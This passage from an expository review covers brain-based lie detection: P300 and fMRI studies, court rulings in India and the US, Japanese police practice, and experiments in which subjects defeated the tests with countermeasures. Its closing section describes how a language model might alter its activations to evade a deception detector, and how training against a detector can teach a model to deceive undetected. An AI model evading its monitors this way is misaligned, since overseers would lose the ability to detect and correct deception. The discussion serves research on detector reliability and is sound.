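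This is a stronger claim than the one behind the P300 test, which detects recognition whatever its source. To support it, researchers would need to compare people who had carried out an act with people who had learned the same details by watching or reading, and score the recordings without knowing which group each person was in. No independent laboratory had published such a validation in a peer-reviewed journal when the Pune court relied on the test.

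Experiments with ordinary concealed information tests, which measure bodily responses, give some reason for doubt. In two studies that Ben-Shakhar describes, innocent people who knew the details of a mock crime were indistinguishable from guilty ones when tested immediately afterwards. After a delay, the innocent people reacted less because they had forgotten more of the details. Other researchers tried asking about actions ("Did you kill him with a knife?") instead of facts. In one study this lowered the false positive rate among informed innocent people, but only to 50 percent, and a later study found no benefit.

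In *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010), India's Supreme Court held that the police may not use the polygraph, brain-based tests or narcoanalysis (questioning under a sedating drug) on a person without consent. The court reasoned that the results convey what the person knows, much as testimony does, so a forced test violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination. It also found that forced testing violates the right to personal liberty. Even the results of a voluntary test are not admissible, because the subject doesn't consciously control the responses. However, a court may admit evidence that the police later find with the test's help.

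The judges discussed the tests' reliability, but the ban on compulsion would apply even to a perfectly reliable test. The court reaffirmed the rule in June 2025, in *Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar*, when it overturned a High Court order that had accepted a police plan to use narcoanalysis on the accused. Indian police may still use brain tests to look for leads if the suspect agrees.

### Japan: a narrower question, usually without EEG

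The strongest case for the concealed information test comes from Japan, where about 100 police examiners use it in roughly 5,000 cases a year. *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* (Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka, 2019) explains that examiners record skin conductance, breathing, heart rate and pulse instead of EEG because those signals are easier to measure outside a laboratory. The Japanese police no longer use the comparison question test.

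The examinee has to consent. In an interview beforehand, the examiner asks what he already knows about the crime and drops any question whose answer he admits knowing. The examiner then shows him each list of items and asks whether any of them worries him. If he bought a watch a few days ago, the examiner may have to remove "watch" from the list of stolen jewellery. A practice run with a playing card shows how he reacts to something he recognises. A typical examination has four to seven questions, and the examiner usually repeats each one three to five times in different orders.

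The examiners work for police forensic laboratories. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* (Matsuda, Nittono and Allen, 2012) reports that they state only whether the person recognises each detail and leave investigators to judge whether he is guilty. The examiners also urge investigators to arrange the test early, before details leak, and they choose central features of the crime that a culprit is likely to remember.

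In a laboratory study, 36 Japanese examiners judged charts from 152 people without knowing which of them had committed a mock crime. They called 20.4 percent of cases inconclusive. In the rest, they detected 86.4 percent of the guilty and cleared 94.5 percent of the innocent. Evidence from real cases is thinner. One study covered 38 suspects who knew details of the crime, as later investigation confirmed. Skin conductance, the best single measure, detected this knowledge on 52.5 percent of individual questions. Examiners combine several measures, so they should do better in practice, but the study included no innocent people, so it can't provide a false positive rate.

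Two field studies of Israeli police cases found false positive rates of 2 and 5 percent, but the tests missed 42 and 20 percent of the guilty. Guilty people were therefore 29 times as likely as innocent people to test positive in the first study and 16 times as likely in the second, compared with 5 times for the polygraph at the "suspicious" threshold in the National Research Council's example. On these figures, a positive result is much stronger evidence than a failed polygraph, but a negative result proves little. Ben-Shakhar suspects that the Israeli tests missed so many people partly because they averaged only about two questions and came right after a comparison question test. He also notes that field studies of this test have the same problem with confessions as polygraph field studies.

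The laboratory evidence is also narrow. Orthey, Tsuyama and colleagues (2026) observe in *The effect of age-related decline in physiological activity* that almost all of it comes from healthy young students, although bodily responses weaken with age and Japan's population is aging.

The method also needs secret details, which many crimes don't provide. By one estimate, only 13.1 percent of the FBI's polygraph cases could have used it. Ben-Shakhar finds this hard to reconcile with Japan's experience, and gives more weight to American examiners' attachment to the different method they learned in training. General employee screening, though, often has no known event to ask about.

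Japan's Supreme Court admitted polygraph results as evidence in 1968, but courts discuss them in only a few of the 5,000 cases a year. In those cases, lawyers and judges often ask whether the defendant could have learned the detail from an interrogation or a rumour, guessed it, or had some personal reason to react to it. The recording can't show how he came to know it.

### Knowing a plan and intending to carry it out

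Matsuda, Ogawa and Tsuneoka suggest that a suspect who recognises when and where a theft happened, but not where the stolen item had been kept, may only have driven the thief to the scene. The pattern of recognition can help to establish someone's role, but not whether the driver knew that his passenger meant to steal anything, because he could have learned the time and place by being there.

Researchers have tried to extend the test to planned crimes. In one experiment that Ben-Shakhar reviews, skin conductance worked about as well on people who had only planned a mock crime as on those who had carried one out. In another, a P300 test detected 10 of 12 people who had planned a mock terrorist attack, with no false positives, even though the analysis did not assume which details were correct. Ben-Shakhar takes such results as a sign that the test can detect criminal intentions.

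But the test still works by recognition. An informer in the group would recognise the target city, and so would a member who had argued against the attack or a recruit who had since changed his mind. To show that a test detects intention, researchers would have to give everyone the same knowledge of the plan and vary only whether they meant to carry it out.

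## Laboratory fMRI studies of lying and intention

Polygraph examiners look for the stress that may accompany a lie, and EEG examiners look for signs of a memory. Researchers who turned to functional MRI hoped to detect lying more directly, by recording the mental work of producing a lie. Two companies launched in 2006 to sell such tests for use in court, hiring and security investigations (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013, *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector*). In 2012 a federal appeals court upheld a trial judge's decision to keep one company's results from the jury. The laboratory studies behind these tests found differences in brain activity between lying and telling the truth, but did not establish whether the differences came from deception or from something that usually accompanies it.

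### Lies on request

In one of the earliest designs, an experimenter gives a volunteer two playing cards and tells him to admit to holding one and deny holding the other. The volunteer sees a series of cards inside the scanner, including both of his own. The researchers then compare his brain activity during the false denials and the true answers. In a variant with numbers, he picks a number between three and eight and denies having picked any of them, so only one of his denials is a lie.

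Andrew Kozel and colleagues made the task more like a crime. Each volunteer chose a ring or a watch to "steal", put it in a locker and then, in the scanner, denied having taken either. Someone who took the ring was lying about the ring and telling the truth about the watch, so each volunteer gave both true and false answers to very similar questions. The researchers also asked neutral questions, such as whether the volunteer lived in the United States.

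Whether these tasks count as deception depends on the definition. The law review article *Visions of Deception* (Moriarty, 2009) notes that one research group defined deception as trying to convince someone of what the speaker believes is incorrect, and another as purposely misleading someone. The tasks also varied. Some volunteers pressed buttons to answer questions about cards, some pointed to an object that did not hide any money, and some answered aloud and chose when to lie. In most studies the experimenter had told the volunteers to lie and often knew the true answer, so it is doubtful that they misled anyone.

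Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist who wrote a chapter of *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* (Bizzi, Hyman and colleagues, 2009), thought this problem was fatal. A cooperative student who lies because a researcher asked him to is in a very different situation from a defendant facing a serious charge, and a better scanner would not change that. Meier, Ray and colleagues add in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (2021) that a volunteer who lies on instruction never has to decide whether to lie and does not stand to benefit from the lie.

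### The regions that recur

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 23 of these studies, all on healthy young adults. The studies contained 28 independent comparisons of lying with truth-telling, which had identified 321 sites of activity. The analysts used activation likelihood estimation, which measures how closely the sites from different studies overlap on a standard map of the brain and compares that overlap with what would be expected by chance.

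Several regions were active in more studies than chance would explain. They included the upper and lower parts of the outer prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, the inferior parietal lobule (towards the back), the anterior insula (in a fold beneath the surface), and a strip of frontal cortex near the midline. But no region was active in all or nearly all of the studies.

Some of this variation probably comes from differences in scanner strength, sample size, and the thresholds research groups set for calling a region active. However, Ben-Shakhar observes that even studies with similar procedures did not fully replicate one another.

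The brain activity associated with lying also varies with the kind of lie. In *Lying about the Valence of Affective Pictures*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2010) told 13 men to lie about whether pictures were pleasant or unpleasant, and found that this activity differed between the two kinds of picture. In *The Neural Correlates of Identity Faking and Concealment*, Ding, Du and colleagues (2012) showed people a sequence of names and asked them either to hide their own identity or to fake another. Hiding an identity raised activity in the right insula and in the lower frontal lobe on both sides, while faking one raised it in a different set of regions, including part of the visual cortex.

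Brain activity during lying can depend on whether people believe a lie detector is on. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* (2013), volunteers committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a scanner. The researchers told them that a lie detector was on during some parts of the interrogation and off during others. In two areas, one near the front of the left temporal lobe and one around the right hippocampus, lying raised activity only when the volunteers thought the detector was on. A classifier trained on people who do not expect to be caught could therefore learn a somewhat different pattern from the one a frightened suspect produces.

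### The same activity without a lie

The recurring regions show that brain activity changes in a consistent way when people lie on instruction. But a volunteer who lies about a card is usually also thinking about a card he has handled and remembered, and several experiments suggest that this memory could account for much of the difference in activity between lying and telling the truth.

Hakun and colleagues tested the idea with the number task. Each volunteer chose a number and then saw a series of numbers in the scanner. In one condition the volunteers denied having chosen their number, and in another they looked at the numbers without answering. The chosen number produced more activity in the outer prefrontal and parietal cortex in both conditions, in all three people tested. The sample was tiny, but the result shows that "lie" activity can appear when nobody is lying. Having picked a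 number may be enough to make it stand out later.

Gamer and colleagues studied memory more directly. Volunteers memorised a banknote and a playing card, then saw these and other items in the scanner. They pressed a button each time an item appeared and had no questions to answer, so they were not lying. The memorised items still produced more activity than the others, in the same prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying.

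These results suggest that some fMRI lie tests work partly as concealed information tests, and so could incriminate someone who recognises an item for an innocent reason.

Some experiments had an even simpler flaw. In one widely cited study with playing cards, volunteers pressed the button that meant a truthful answer much less often than the one that meant a lie. Choosing a rare movement takes different mental work from choosing a common one, so the researchers may have measured that difference instead of deception.

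Mental effort is a harder problem, because it may be part of lying. A liar usually has to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen note that studies regularly find more activity in frontal and parietal areas during lies than during truthful answers, but usually find no areas that are more active during truthful answers. Most neuroscientists infer that lying takes more effort than telling the truth. But effort is not a reliable sign of lying, because lies are not always harder to tell than truths.

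Practice makes lying easier. In an early fMRI study, lies that volunteers had memorised produced less activity than spontaneous lies in every region the researchers had linked to deception except one, which they associated with retrieving memories. A suspect who expects to be questioned has good reason to rehearse. Telling the truth can also be hard, for instance when the events were traumatic or when lying would bring a reward. In 2009 Joshua Greene and Joseph Paxton gave people a chance to win money by cheating. Those who tended to cheat showed more activity in regions involved in self-control both when they behaved dishonestly and when they behaved honestly. Generally honest people did not show this pattern. A detector that relied on activity in these regions could therefore flag a tempted person who decides to tell the truth.

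### Reasoning backwards from a brain region

Inferring a lie from activity in a brain region has the same weakness as inferring one from a raised pulse. Neuroscientists use the term "reverse inference" for inferring a mental process from brain activity. An experiment on lying estimates P(activity | lie), the probability of the activity given a lie, but an investigator needs P(lie | activity), the probability of a lie given the activity.

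Suppose a region becomes active during 80 percent of lies. Suppose it also becomes active during 10 percent of easy truthful answers, such as "Yes, I live in the United States", and during 60 percent of difficult ones, such as an account of a confusing business deal from years ago. If half of all answers are lies and the truthful ones are easy, then

P(lie | activity) = 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.89

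If the truthful answers are difficult, the probability that the region is active during a truthful answer rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The probability that activity indicates a lie then falls to 0.57, not much better than a coin toss, only because truthful answers now activate the region more often. If, in addition, only one answer in ten is a lie, the probability drops to 0.13.

An experimenter who compares lies with easy truths will get an impressive result that is weak evidence of how well the method would work in an interrogation. To find that out, researchers would have to measure how often honest people produce the same brain activity when they are doing something difficult, frightening or memorable.

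Reverse inference can have some value, but the regions in the meta-analysis are a poor basis for it because they are also involved in attention, memory and self-control, which people use all the time.

fMRI scans also can't establish that a region helps to cause a lie, because they only record activity that accompanies it. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen suggest following up scans with methods that change brain activity. For example, stimulating the frontal lobes through the skull slowed people's untruthful answers in one experiment and made people better at deceiving in another. Such experiments can narrow down which regions matter for lying, but honest people may need the same regions for other tasks.

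### From an average to one person

Most fMRI studies report group averages. Marcus Raichle, a neuroscientist and another contributor to the volume by Bizzi and colleagues, explains that a comparison image from one person is noisy, so researchers average images from many people. Averaging is a powerful way to find what brains have in common, but it hides the differences between individuals, and a court or an employer wants to know about an individual.

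A brain region can be more active on average when people lie, yet less active in many individuals. Suppose lying raises activity in a region by an average of half a standard deviation, where the standard deviation measures how much the rise varies between people. In a sample of 36 people, the test statistic is 0.5 × √36 = 3, which scientists would readily accept as a real effect. But if the rises follow a normal curve, 31 percent of people have less activity in that region when they lie.

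A minority of studies have tried to classify individuals, using tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Many took a person's scans from a set of lies and a set of truths and tried to tell the sets apart, with reported accuracies of 69 to 100 percent. Judging a single answer is harder because there is nothing to average. By 2014 only two analyses had reported results for single answers, with accuracies of 78 and 88 percent. Both used the same recordings, from the card study in which one button press was much rarer than the other.

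Telling a liar from an honest person is a different task, because each person tells only lies or only truths about the event. Kozel and colleagues tried this in 2009. First, 36 volunteers lied about a mock crime, and the method detected the lie in 25 of them. People from this group then did a second task, in which some carried out a mock act of sabotage and others did not, but all of them denied it.

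The method flagged everyone who had committed the sabotage (100 percent sensitivity) but also 67 percent of those who had not (33 percent specificity), giving a balanced accuracy of 0.67. A failed test therefore multiplied the odds of guilt by only about 1.5, compared with five for the polygraph in the National Research Council's "suspicious" example.

No saboteur passed, but the sample was too small to establish that a pass is strong evidence of honesty. Even if all 25 people had been saboteurs, a test that misses 11 percent of saboteurs would have caught every one about one time in 20. Only some of them were saboteurs, so the chance of catching them all was higher. The researchers had also excluded the 11 people on whom the method had already failed, and an unscreened suspect might well be someone on whom it would fail.

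Suspects may differ from volunteers in other ways. When researchers scanned offenders with antisocial personality disorder, a large proportion did not show the usual prefrontal response while lying on instruction. Age, anxiety and psychiatric illness can also change brain activity. A suspect may also try to spoil the scan, which a volunteer has no reason to do.

One comparison does favour fMRI over the polygraph. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* (Opancina, Sebek and Janjic, 2024) cites a trial in which the same people took a concealed information test in a scanner and on a polygraph, in varying order. Experts reading the scans were 24 percent more likely to detect the concealed information than experts reading the polygraph charts. Testing the same people on both instruments is a fair way to compare them, but both groups of experts were looking for recognition,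 not lies, and a court could not work out from the relative figure alone how many honest people the scanner would incriminate.

### Letting people choose to lie

More recent experiments let participants deceive each other for money instead of instructing them to lie. This gives participants a motive to lie, but it also introduces a new confound, because the person who lies is usually the one who has decided to take the larger share.

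Some earlier evidence suggested that greed, or at least an interest in rewards, could be mistaken for dishonesty in a brain scan. Nobuhito Abe and Joshua Greene reported in 2014 that the response of the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain, to an expected reward predicted how dishonestly people behaved in a separate task. This signal may help predict who will cheat, but it can't show whether a particular statement is a lie, because it appears even when nobody has said anything.

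*The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (2015) examined intention by letting one player choose freely whether to send another a true or false message. The researchers counted a true message as deceptive if the sender expected the receiver not to follow it. For example, a player might truthfully say "take the left box" because he expects his opponent to go right. The researchers concluded that brain activity can reveal the sender's true intention even when the message is true. This task is closer to strategic deception than giving a false answer about a card. But a sender who expects disbelief has also thought about what the other player thinks of him, so the activity might come from that extra reasoning.

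Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, tested directly whether a brain-based predictor detects deception or selfishness. Forty people at Peking University played two games, and the researchers analysed the 33 who had varied their choices enough. In each round the participant, as sender, saw two ways of dividing money, for example $10 for himself and $7 for the receiver, or the reverse. The sender had to recommend one to the receiver, who would then choose without seeing the amounts.

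In the deception game, the sender chose between statements of fact, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". He had to lie to recommend the option that favoured himself. The control game had the same options and payoffs, but the messages took the form "I prefer that you choose option A", so he could be just as selfish without saying anything false. Senders recommended the selfish option less often when it required a lie (54.6 percent of the time) than when it did not (61.9 percent).

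The researchers trained a predictor on the deception game and tested it each time on a person left out of the training. Given two average images from that person, one for lies and one for truths, it sorted them correctly for 26 of the 33 people, or 78.8 percent. On single messages its AUROC was only 0.566, so much of the apparent success depended on averaging across many messages from the same person.

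They then applied the same predictor to the control game, which involved no lying. It separated selfish from generous choices for 23 of the 33 people (69.7 percent), and its AUROC on single choices was 0.554. Neither result differed significantly from its performance on lies. When the researchers mixed lies with selfish but honest choices, the predictor could not distinguish between them, a failure that testing on the deception game alone would not have revealed.

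Lee and colleagues went on to remove the shared signal. Their predictor, like the linear probe described earlier, is a list of weights w, one for each small volume of the brain. Let c be another list that records how strongly activity in each volume varies with selfishness in the control game. If w · c is positive, the predictor tends to give selfish choices a higher score. The correction subtracts part of c from the weights:

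w′ = w − λ (w · c / c · c) c

With λ = 1, w′ · c is exactly zero, so the new weights no longer track selfishness in the data used to calculate c. The researchers tuned λ so that this was also true for people who were not in those data.

The corrected predictor kept almost all of its modest ability to distinguish lies from truths, with an AUROC of 0.560 on single messages. It also distinguished lies from selfish but honest choices better than chance (AUROC 0.533, p = 0.018), which is the best evidence here that the brain signal contains something more specific to lying than selfishness. But the effect is very weak. Given one lie and one selfish but honest message, the predictor would score the lie higher about 53 times in 100.

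Three simpler corrections did worse. Removing the brain regions that tracked selfishness also removed useful information about lying, because the two signals often occurred in the same regions. Even with every choice in the control game relabelled as truthful, the predictor could still give selfish choices higher scores than generous ones. Statistically removing the choices in the control game from those in the deception game also reduced accuracy.

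Once the selfishness signal was removed, an area of the visual system at the back of the left hemisphere that had predicted lies well no longer did so. The superior frontal gyrus, which earlier meta-analyses had linked to lying, still predicted lies. Lee and colleagues point out that only the deception game required people to think about whether a message was true, so the remaining signal could come from checking a sentence against the facts rather than from deception. They suggest further control games that vary the mental effort or the social reasoning involved. Each game could rule out only an alternative explanation that researchers had thought to test.

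### Decoding a private choice

Some researchers have tried to detect what a person is thinking about instead of whether the person is lying. Kanwisher and Kathy O'Craven asked people in a scanner to imagine a famous face or a familiar place, with a new instruction every 12 seconds. One brain area responds most to faces and another to places, even when people only imagine them. From a plot of activity in the two areas, Kanwisher correctly identified the kind of image in more than 80 percent of single trials. She stresses that this was possible because she had only two alternatives to distinguish, already knew which areas to look at and had selected cooperative people who were good at forming mental images.

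John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues applied decoding to intentions in 2007. Participants privately chose whether to add or subtract two numbers, and the researchers tried to identify the choice from brain activity recorded before they did the calculation. All participants knew both options, so signs of recognition in the brain activity could not reveal which one they had chosen.

But the intention was very simple. A classifier that separates "add" from "subtract" has learned the brain activity patterns of two arithmetic plans that people formed seconds or minutes earlier at a researcher's request. An investigator looking for a planned attack has no list of two options and no labelled scans of the suspect planning each one. The choice to subtract also involves no motive, and it may be possible to detect what a person is about to do without learning why.

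### Knowing and reckless couriers

Criminal law distinguishes between states of mind. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American states follow, a courier who is sure that her suitcase contains drugs acts knowingly. If she is only aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it does, she acts recklessly and usually faces a lighter sentence. Jurors find the distinction difficult. In an earlier study, people given descriptions of crimes confused the two states about 45 percent of the time.

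Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, tested whether brain scans could distinguish knowledge from recklessness. They showed 40 people between one and five suitcases, one of which held valuable contents, and asked whether they would carry a suitcase picked at random through a checkpoint. When participants saw only one suitcase, they knew they would be carrying the contents, but when they saw five, they knew only that there was a 20 percent risk. Another picture showed ten tunnels, some with guards, to indicate how likely a search was. Half the participants saw the guards before the suitcases, and half saw the suitcases first.

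The researchers used only the trials in which people agreed to carry a suitcase. They trained classifiers to distinguish trials with one suitcase from trials with more than one, using brain activity at the moment the suitcases appeared.

| Suitcases in the reckless condition | AUROC, guards first | Correct, guards first | AUROC, suitcases first | Correct, suitcases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (50% risk) | 0.68 | 55% | 0.26 | 32% |
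| Three (33% risk) | 0.92 | 80% | 0.38 | 35% |
| Four (25% risk) | 0.82 | 76% | 0.35 | 34% |
| Five (20% risk) | 0.79 | 71% | 0.29 | 32% |

For people who saw the guards first, the classifiers did clearly better than chance when the reckless courier faced a risk of a third or less, but at a risk of 50 percent the result was not statistically significant. This weakness matters because a court is more likely to need help when a defendant was nearly certain than when she thought the risk was small.

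The classifiers did not beat chance at any level of risk for people who saw the suitcases before the guards. Yet a courier who sees a single suitcase knows what she is carrying whether or not she has seen the guards, so the law would put both groups in the same category. If the classifier works on only one group, it probably depends on something besides knowledge, such as how people weigh a decision once they have all the facts. Vilares and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the suitcases first may have been waiting for the remaining information before they worked out the risks.

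The failure does help answer another objection, that the classifier might only have been detecting the number of suitcases on the screen. More suitcases appeared in the reckless trials, and activity in the visual cortex was among the best signs of recklessness. But both groups saw the same pictures, so a classifier that relied on the number of suitcases should have worked equally well in both. The researchers also repeated the analysis using only trials with no risk of a search, and found the same brain areas.

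The scans may still have revealed only ordinary certainty and uncertainty. The instructions described the contents as documents or microchip processors and avoided the word "contraband" so as not to put off people who dislike breaking the law. Nobody risked prison. Vilares and colleagues expect some of the same activity to appear in a gambling task with the same odds. They predict that other areas, which earlier research had linked to moral decisions, would not respond, but they had not yet run that comparison.

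The researchers also reject the idea that courts could replace a judgment about a defendant's state of mind with a brain scan. They scanned people at the moment of the decision, whereas a defendant would be scanned months or years later, if at all. They could train the classifier to recognize knowledge only because they had shown each courier the suitcases and so already knew what she knew.

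## Experiments in which subjects tried to defeat the test

A guilty suspect, unlike a laboratory volunteer, has good reason to use countermeasures, meaning anything a person does to defeat or distort the test.

Some experts expected brain-based tests to resist countermeasures. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld (2012) quote a prediction that people were unlikely to beat such a test, which records signals only a few hundred milliseconds after an item appears. But the National Research Council said in 2003 that nobody knew whether simple tricks could defeat EEG tests, and experiments soon showed that they could.

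### Secret responses to irrelevant items

In 2004 Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues reported teaching students to beat a test modelled on Farwell and Donchin's, in *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*. The students learned to make the irrelevant items meaningful too, so that the probe would no longer stand out.

The experiment had 33 undergraduates in three groups of 11. Two groups committed a mock crime, such as stealing a ring from a desk drawer, and memorised six details of it. The third group was innocent. One of the guilty groups also learned to respond secretly to irrelevant items. They pressed a finger imperceptibly against the leg for one category of item, wiggled a toe inside the shoe for another, and imagined the experimenter slapping them for a third. The table shows how many people in each group were classified as guilty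 under each of three kinds of analysis.

| Analysis | Guilty | Guilty, using countermeasure | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the P300 | 9 of 11 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Farwell and Donchin's method | 6 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Reaction time | 10 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The countermeasure cut the detection rate based on P300 size from 82 to 18 percent. The paper reports a p-value of 0.08 for this drop, but Fisher's exact test on the printed counts gives about 0.009, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Farwell and Donchin's method did no worse against the countermeasure, but it missed nearly half of the guilty students in both groups.

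On these figures, passing the test divides the odds of guilt by five if the suspect does not use the countermeasure. If every guilty suspect would use it, passing reduces the odds by only a tenth, so it provides almost no evidence of innocence.

Secret responses take time, so an examiner might try to detect them by looking for slow button presses. The countermeasure group was slower on average, but at least five of its members were as fast as guilty students who used no countermeasure, and all five beat the P300 test. Rosenfeld and colleagues expected that highly motivated people could get faster with practice.

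Counting backwards by sevens, another countermeasure, had little effect in a pilot study by the same laboratory and in another group's experiment. Counting only distracts the subject, whereas the toe wiggles interfere with the comparison between probe and irrelevant items.

In a second experiment, one group took a simpler test, with a single crime detail, in three different weeks. The test detected 12 of 13 people in the first week and 6 of 12 in the second, when they used a countermeasure. In the third week they used none, yet the test still detected only 7 of 12. Slow responses had revealed the countermeasure in the second week, but by the third week reaction times were close to those in the first. Everyone in the experiment had learned the countermeasure, so the results can't separate its lasting effects from the effects of repeating the test.

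In *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013) found that volunteers could suppress brain activity associated with remembering, which significantly reduced the detection of guilt. The researchers concluded that memory tests are wrongly based on the assumption that people can't control this activity.

### Hiding a memory in the scanner

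fMRI has a similar weakness. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis and colleagues trained volunteers to use covert physical countermeasures designed for a particular fMRI lie test, and these disrupted detection. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen cite the experiment as a clear demonstration of how easily trained people can fool a scan.

An examiner might spot a physical movement but cannot see a purely mental strategy. Uncapher, Boyd-Meredith and colleagues (2015), in *Goal-Directed Modulation of Neural Memory Patterns*, tested such a strategy on 24 men. The men memorised 200 photographs of faces by inventing stories about them. The next day, in a scanner, they saw those faces mixed with 200 new ones.

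For the first half of the session, the men reported honestly whether they recognised each face. The researchers then asked them to hide their memories from a computer. When they recognised a face, they were to answer "new" and concentrate on the lighting and edges in the photograph. When a face was new, they were to answer "old" and think about someone they knew who looked similar.

The researchers trained a classifier on the honest trials to distinguish correctly recognised faces from correctly rejected ones. Its AUROC was 0.67 on other honest trials but 0.51, no better than chance, on the concealment trials. Even for the tenth of trials where the classifier was most confident, accuracy fell from 73 percent on honest trials to 52 percent on concealment trials. The men had received their instructions only minutes earlier, inside the scanner.

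A classifier could still detect a faint trace of memory on the concealment trials. Using activity from four to six seconds after a face appeared, it achieved an AUROC of 0.55, and it did better on men with stronger memories. Later in each trial, the countermeasure could reverse the result. When the researchers applied a classifier trained on early activity from the honest trials to activity from eight to ten seconds after the face appeared, the AUROC was 0.43, meaning that the classifier tended to mistake recognised faces for new ones and vice versa.

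The concealment runs always came after the honest ones, so fatigue or the change of task might explain some of the failure. Uncapher and colleagues found no decline across the honest runs, which counts against fatigue. The change of task is harder to rule out. In an earlier experiment, decoding fell to near chance when people rated the attractiveness of faces instead of judging whether they remembered them, although nobody had asked them to hide anything. But similar classifiers had worked across very different memory tasks, including one with photographs from cameras that participants had worn. Uncapher and colleagues therefore attribute the failure at least partly to the countermeasures.

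They also trained a new classifier on the concealment trials. Its AUROC on other concealment trials was 0.78, higher than the original classifier's on honest ones. But it relied mainly on brain regions involved in the two strategies (studying a photograph and calling up another memory), so it was probably detecting the strategies at least as much as recognition. On honest trials its AUROC was only 0.52. To use this approach, an investigator would need recordings of people hiding known memories in the same way the suspect does.

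### Tests designed to resist countermeasures

Rosenfeld's laboratory responded to its own findings with the Complex Trial Protocol, which splits each trial into two parts. The subject first presses a button to acknowledge the probe or irrelevant item, then responds separately to a target. A secret response to an irrelevant item tends to delay the first button press. In the first two studies, detection rates exceeded 90 percent and false positive rates ranged from 0 to 8 percent. Labkovsky and Rosenfeld report that the protocol resisted the earlier countermeasures in three studies.

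Some versions of the test did much worse. *Assigned Versus Random Countermeasure-Like Responses in the P300-Based Complex Trial Protocol* (Meixner, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2009) compared two kinds of extra response. With random responses, the test detected 11 of 12 guilty people who were not trying to beat it, but only 4 of 11 who were. With assigned responses, it detected 8 of 15 who were not trying to beat it and 7 of 16 who were. Neither version produced a false positive. The researchers suggest that the extra responses lowered detection by making the task too demanding. Later studies by the same laboratory found that more refined countermeasures could partly defeat the protocol. Rosenfeld's 2019 review, *P300 in detecting concealed information and deception*, still described the protocol as only a possible approach to the problem.

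Another option is to detect the countermeasure itself. *P900* (2013) explores whether a brain response about 900 milliseconds after an item could reveal countermeasure use. But innocent people use countermeasures too. Rosenfeld and colleagues cite a polygraph experiment in which 67.7 percent of guilty subjects and 45.8 percent of innocent ones reported trying them. At those rates, detecting a countermeasure, even with a perfect detector, would multiply the odds of guilt by only about 1.5. The National Research Council doubted that innocent people would try countermeasures as often when the stakes were high. There were no comparable figures for concealed information tests.

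Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, tried to prevent the secret responses by showing people first names at a rate of ten per second. At this speed, people still tend to notice their own name and produce a P300, but they rarely notice the irrelevant names and so have little chance to respond to them secretly.

One of the 15 names in each sequence was either the subject's real name, a false name he had adopted, or one of two irrelevant names that recurred across sequences. The subjects had to deny seeing their real name. The researchers told three of the groups how the detector worked and gave each of these groups a different countermeasure.

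| Countermeasure | Detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 | 0.998 |
| Try not to see one's own name | 8 of 10 | 0.985 |
| Count the irrelevant names | 9 of 10 | 0.950 |
| Pretend an irrelevant name is one's own | 10 of 10 | 0.994 |

The test therefore detected 27 of the 30 people who tried to beat it. To estimate the false positive rate, the researchers tested eight people whose own names they had left out. They analysed each person's recording in six ways and got two false alarms in 48 analyses, or about 4 percent. However, the six analyses of each person are not independent, and the false alarms came from two different people, so the rate for a larger population is uncertain.

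This is the best result here for a test that subjects tried to defeat, but it applies to a narrow problem. People have heard their own names all their lives, and a less familiar detail, such as the colour of a stolen folder, may not stand out at ten items per second. All the subjects were students or staff at one university, and each tried only one strategy. Bowman and colleagues also did not test the kind of memory suppression that Bergström and colleagues studied.

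### Accuracy when the subject chooses the strategy

Suppose a share q of guilty people use a countermeasure. If a test detects a fraction s₁ of them and a fraction s₀ of the other guilty people, its overall sensitivity is

s = (1 − q) s₀ + q s₁

In Rosenfeld's first experiment, the test detected 82% of guilty subjects who cooperated and 18% of those who used a countermeasure. At those rates, it would detect 50% of guilty people if half of them used the countermeasure, and 18% if all of them did. A larger trial with only cooperative subjects would give a more precise detection rate for cooperative subjects, but no information about how many guilty people would use the countermeasure or how often the test would detect those who did.

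Nobody knows q for real suspects, but some people try to beat a test without any coaching. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, the scanning experiment with a sham lie detector, 8 of the 17 volunteers reported trying to avoid detection. Some controlled their breathing or silently repeated that they had stolen nothing, and one delayed truthful answers to confuse the interrogator. They stood to lose only a small gadget, whereas people facing prison have more reason to try to beat the test and to find out how it works.

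The value of s₁ depends on the countermeasure, and researchers can measure it only for the countermeasures they think of. A determined subject would choose the one that works best. If one countermeasure reduces detection to 18 percent, the test would catch at most 18 percent of determined subjects who know it, however well the test resists the others.

### Evasion by a model or by its training

A language model could also become harder to read by deliberately altering its internal activity, much as Uncapher's volunteers turned their attention from a remembered face to the lighting. To do this, the model would need some information about what the detector responds to and some control over its activations.

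Training could produce the same result without the model intending it. Suppose developers penalise a model during training whenever a detector flags its output as deceptive. The model can avoid the penalty either by being honest or by deceiving in a way the detector misses, and training rewards both equally. Similarly, if an agency dismissed everyone who failed a polygraph, any spies left would be people the test had missed, even if none had used a countermeasure. Researchers have found that training a model against a detector can teach it to evade the detector while continuing the unwanted behaviour.

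Developers can reduce this pressure by keeping the detector out of training, but they may not remove it. If they discard every version of a model that the detector flags and keep making new ones until one passes, they may still select a version that the detector misses. They would then need new evidence that the detector works on the version they chose.

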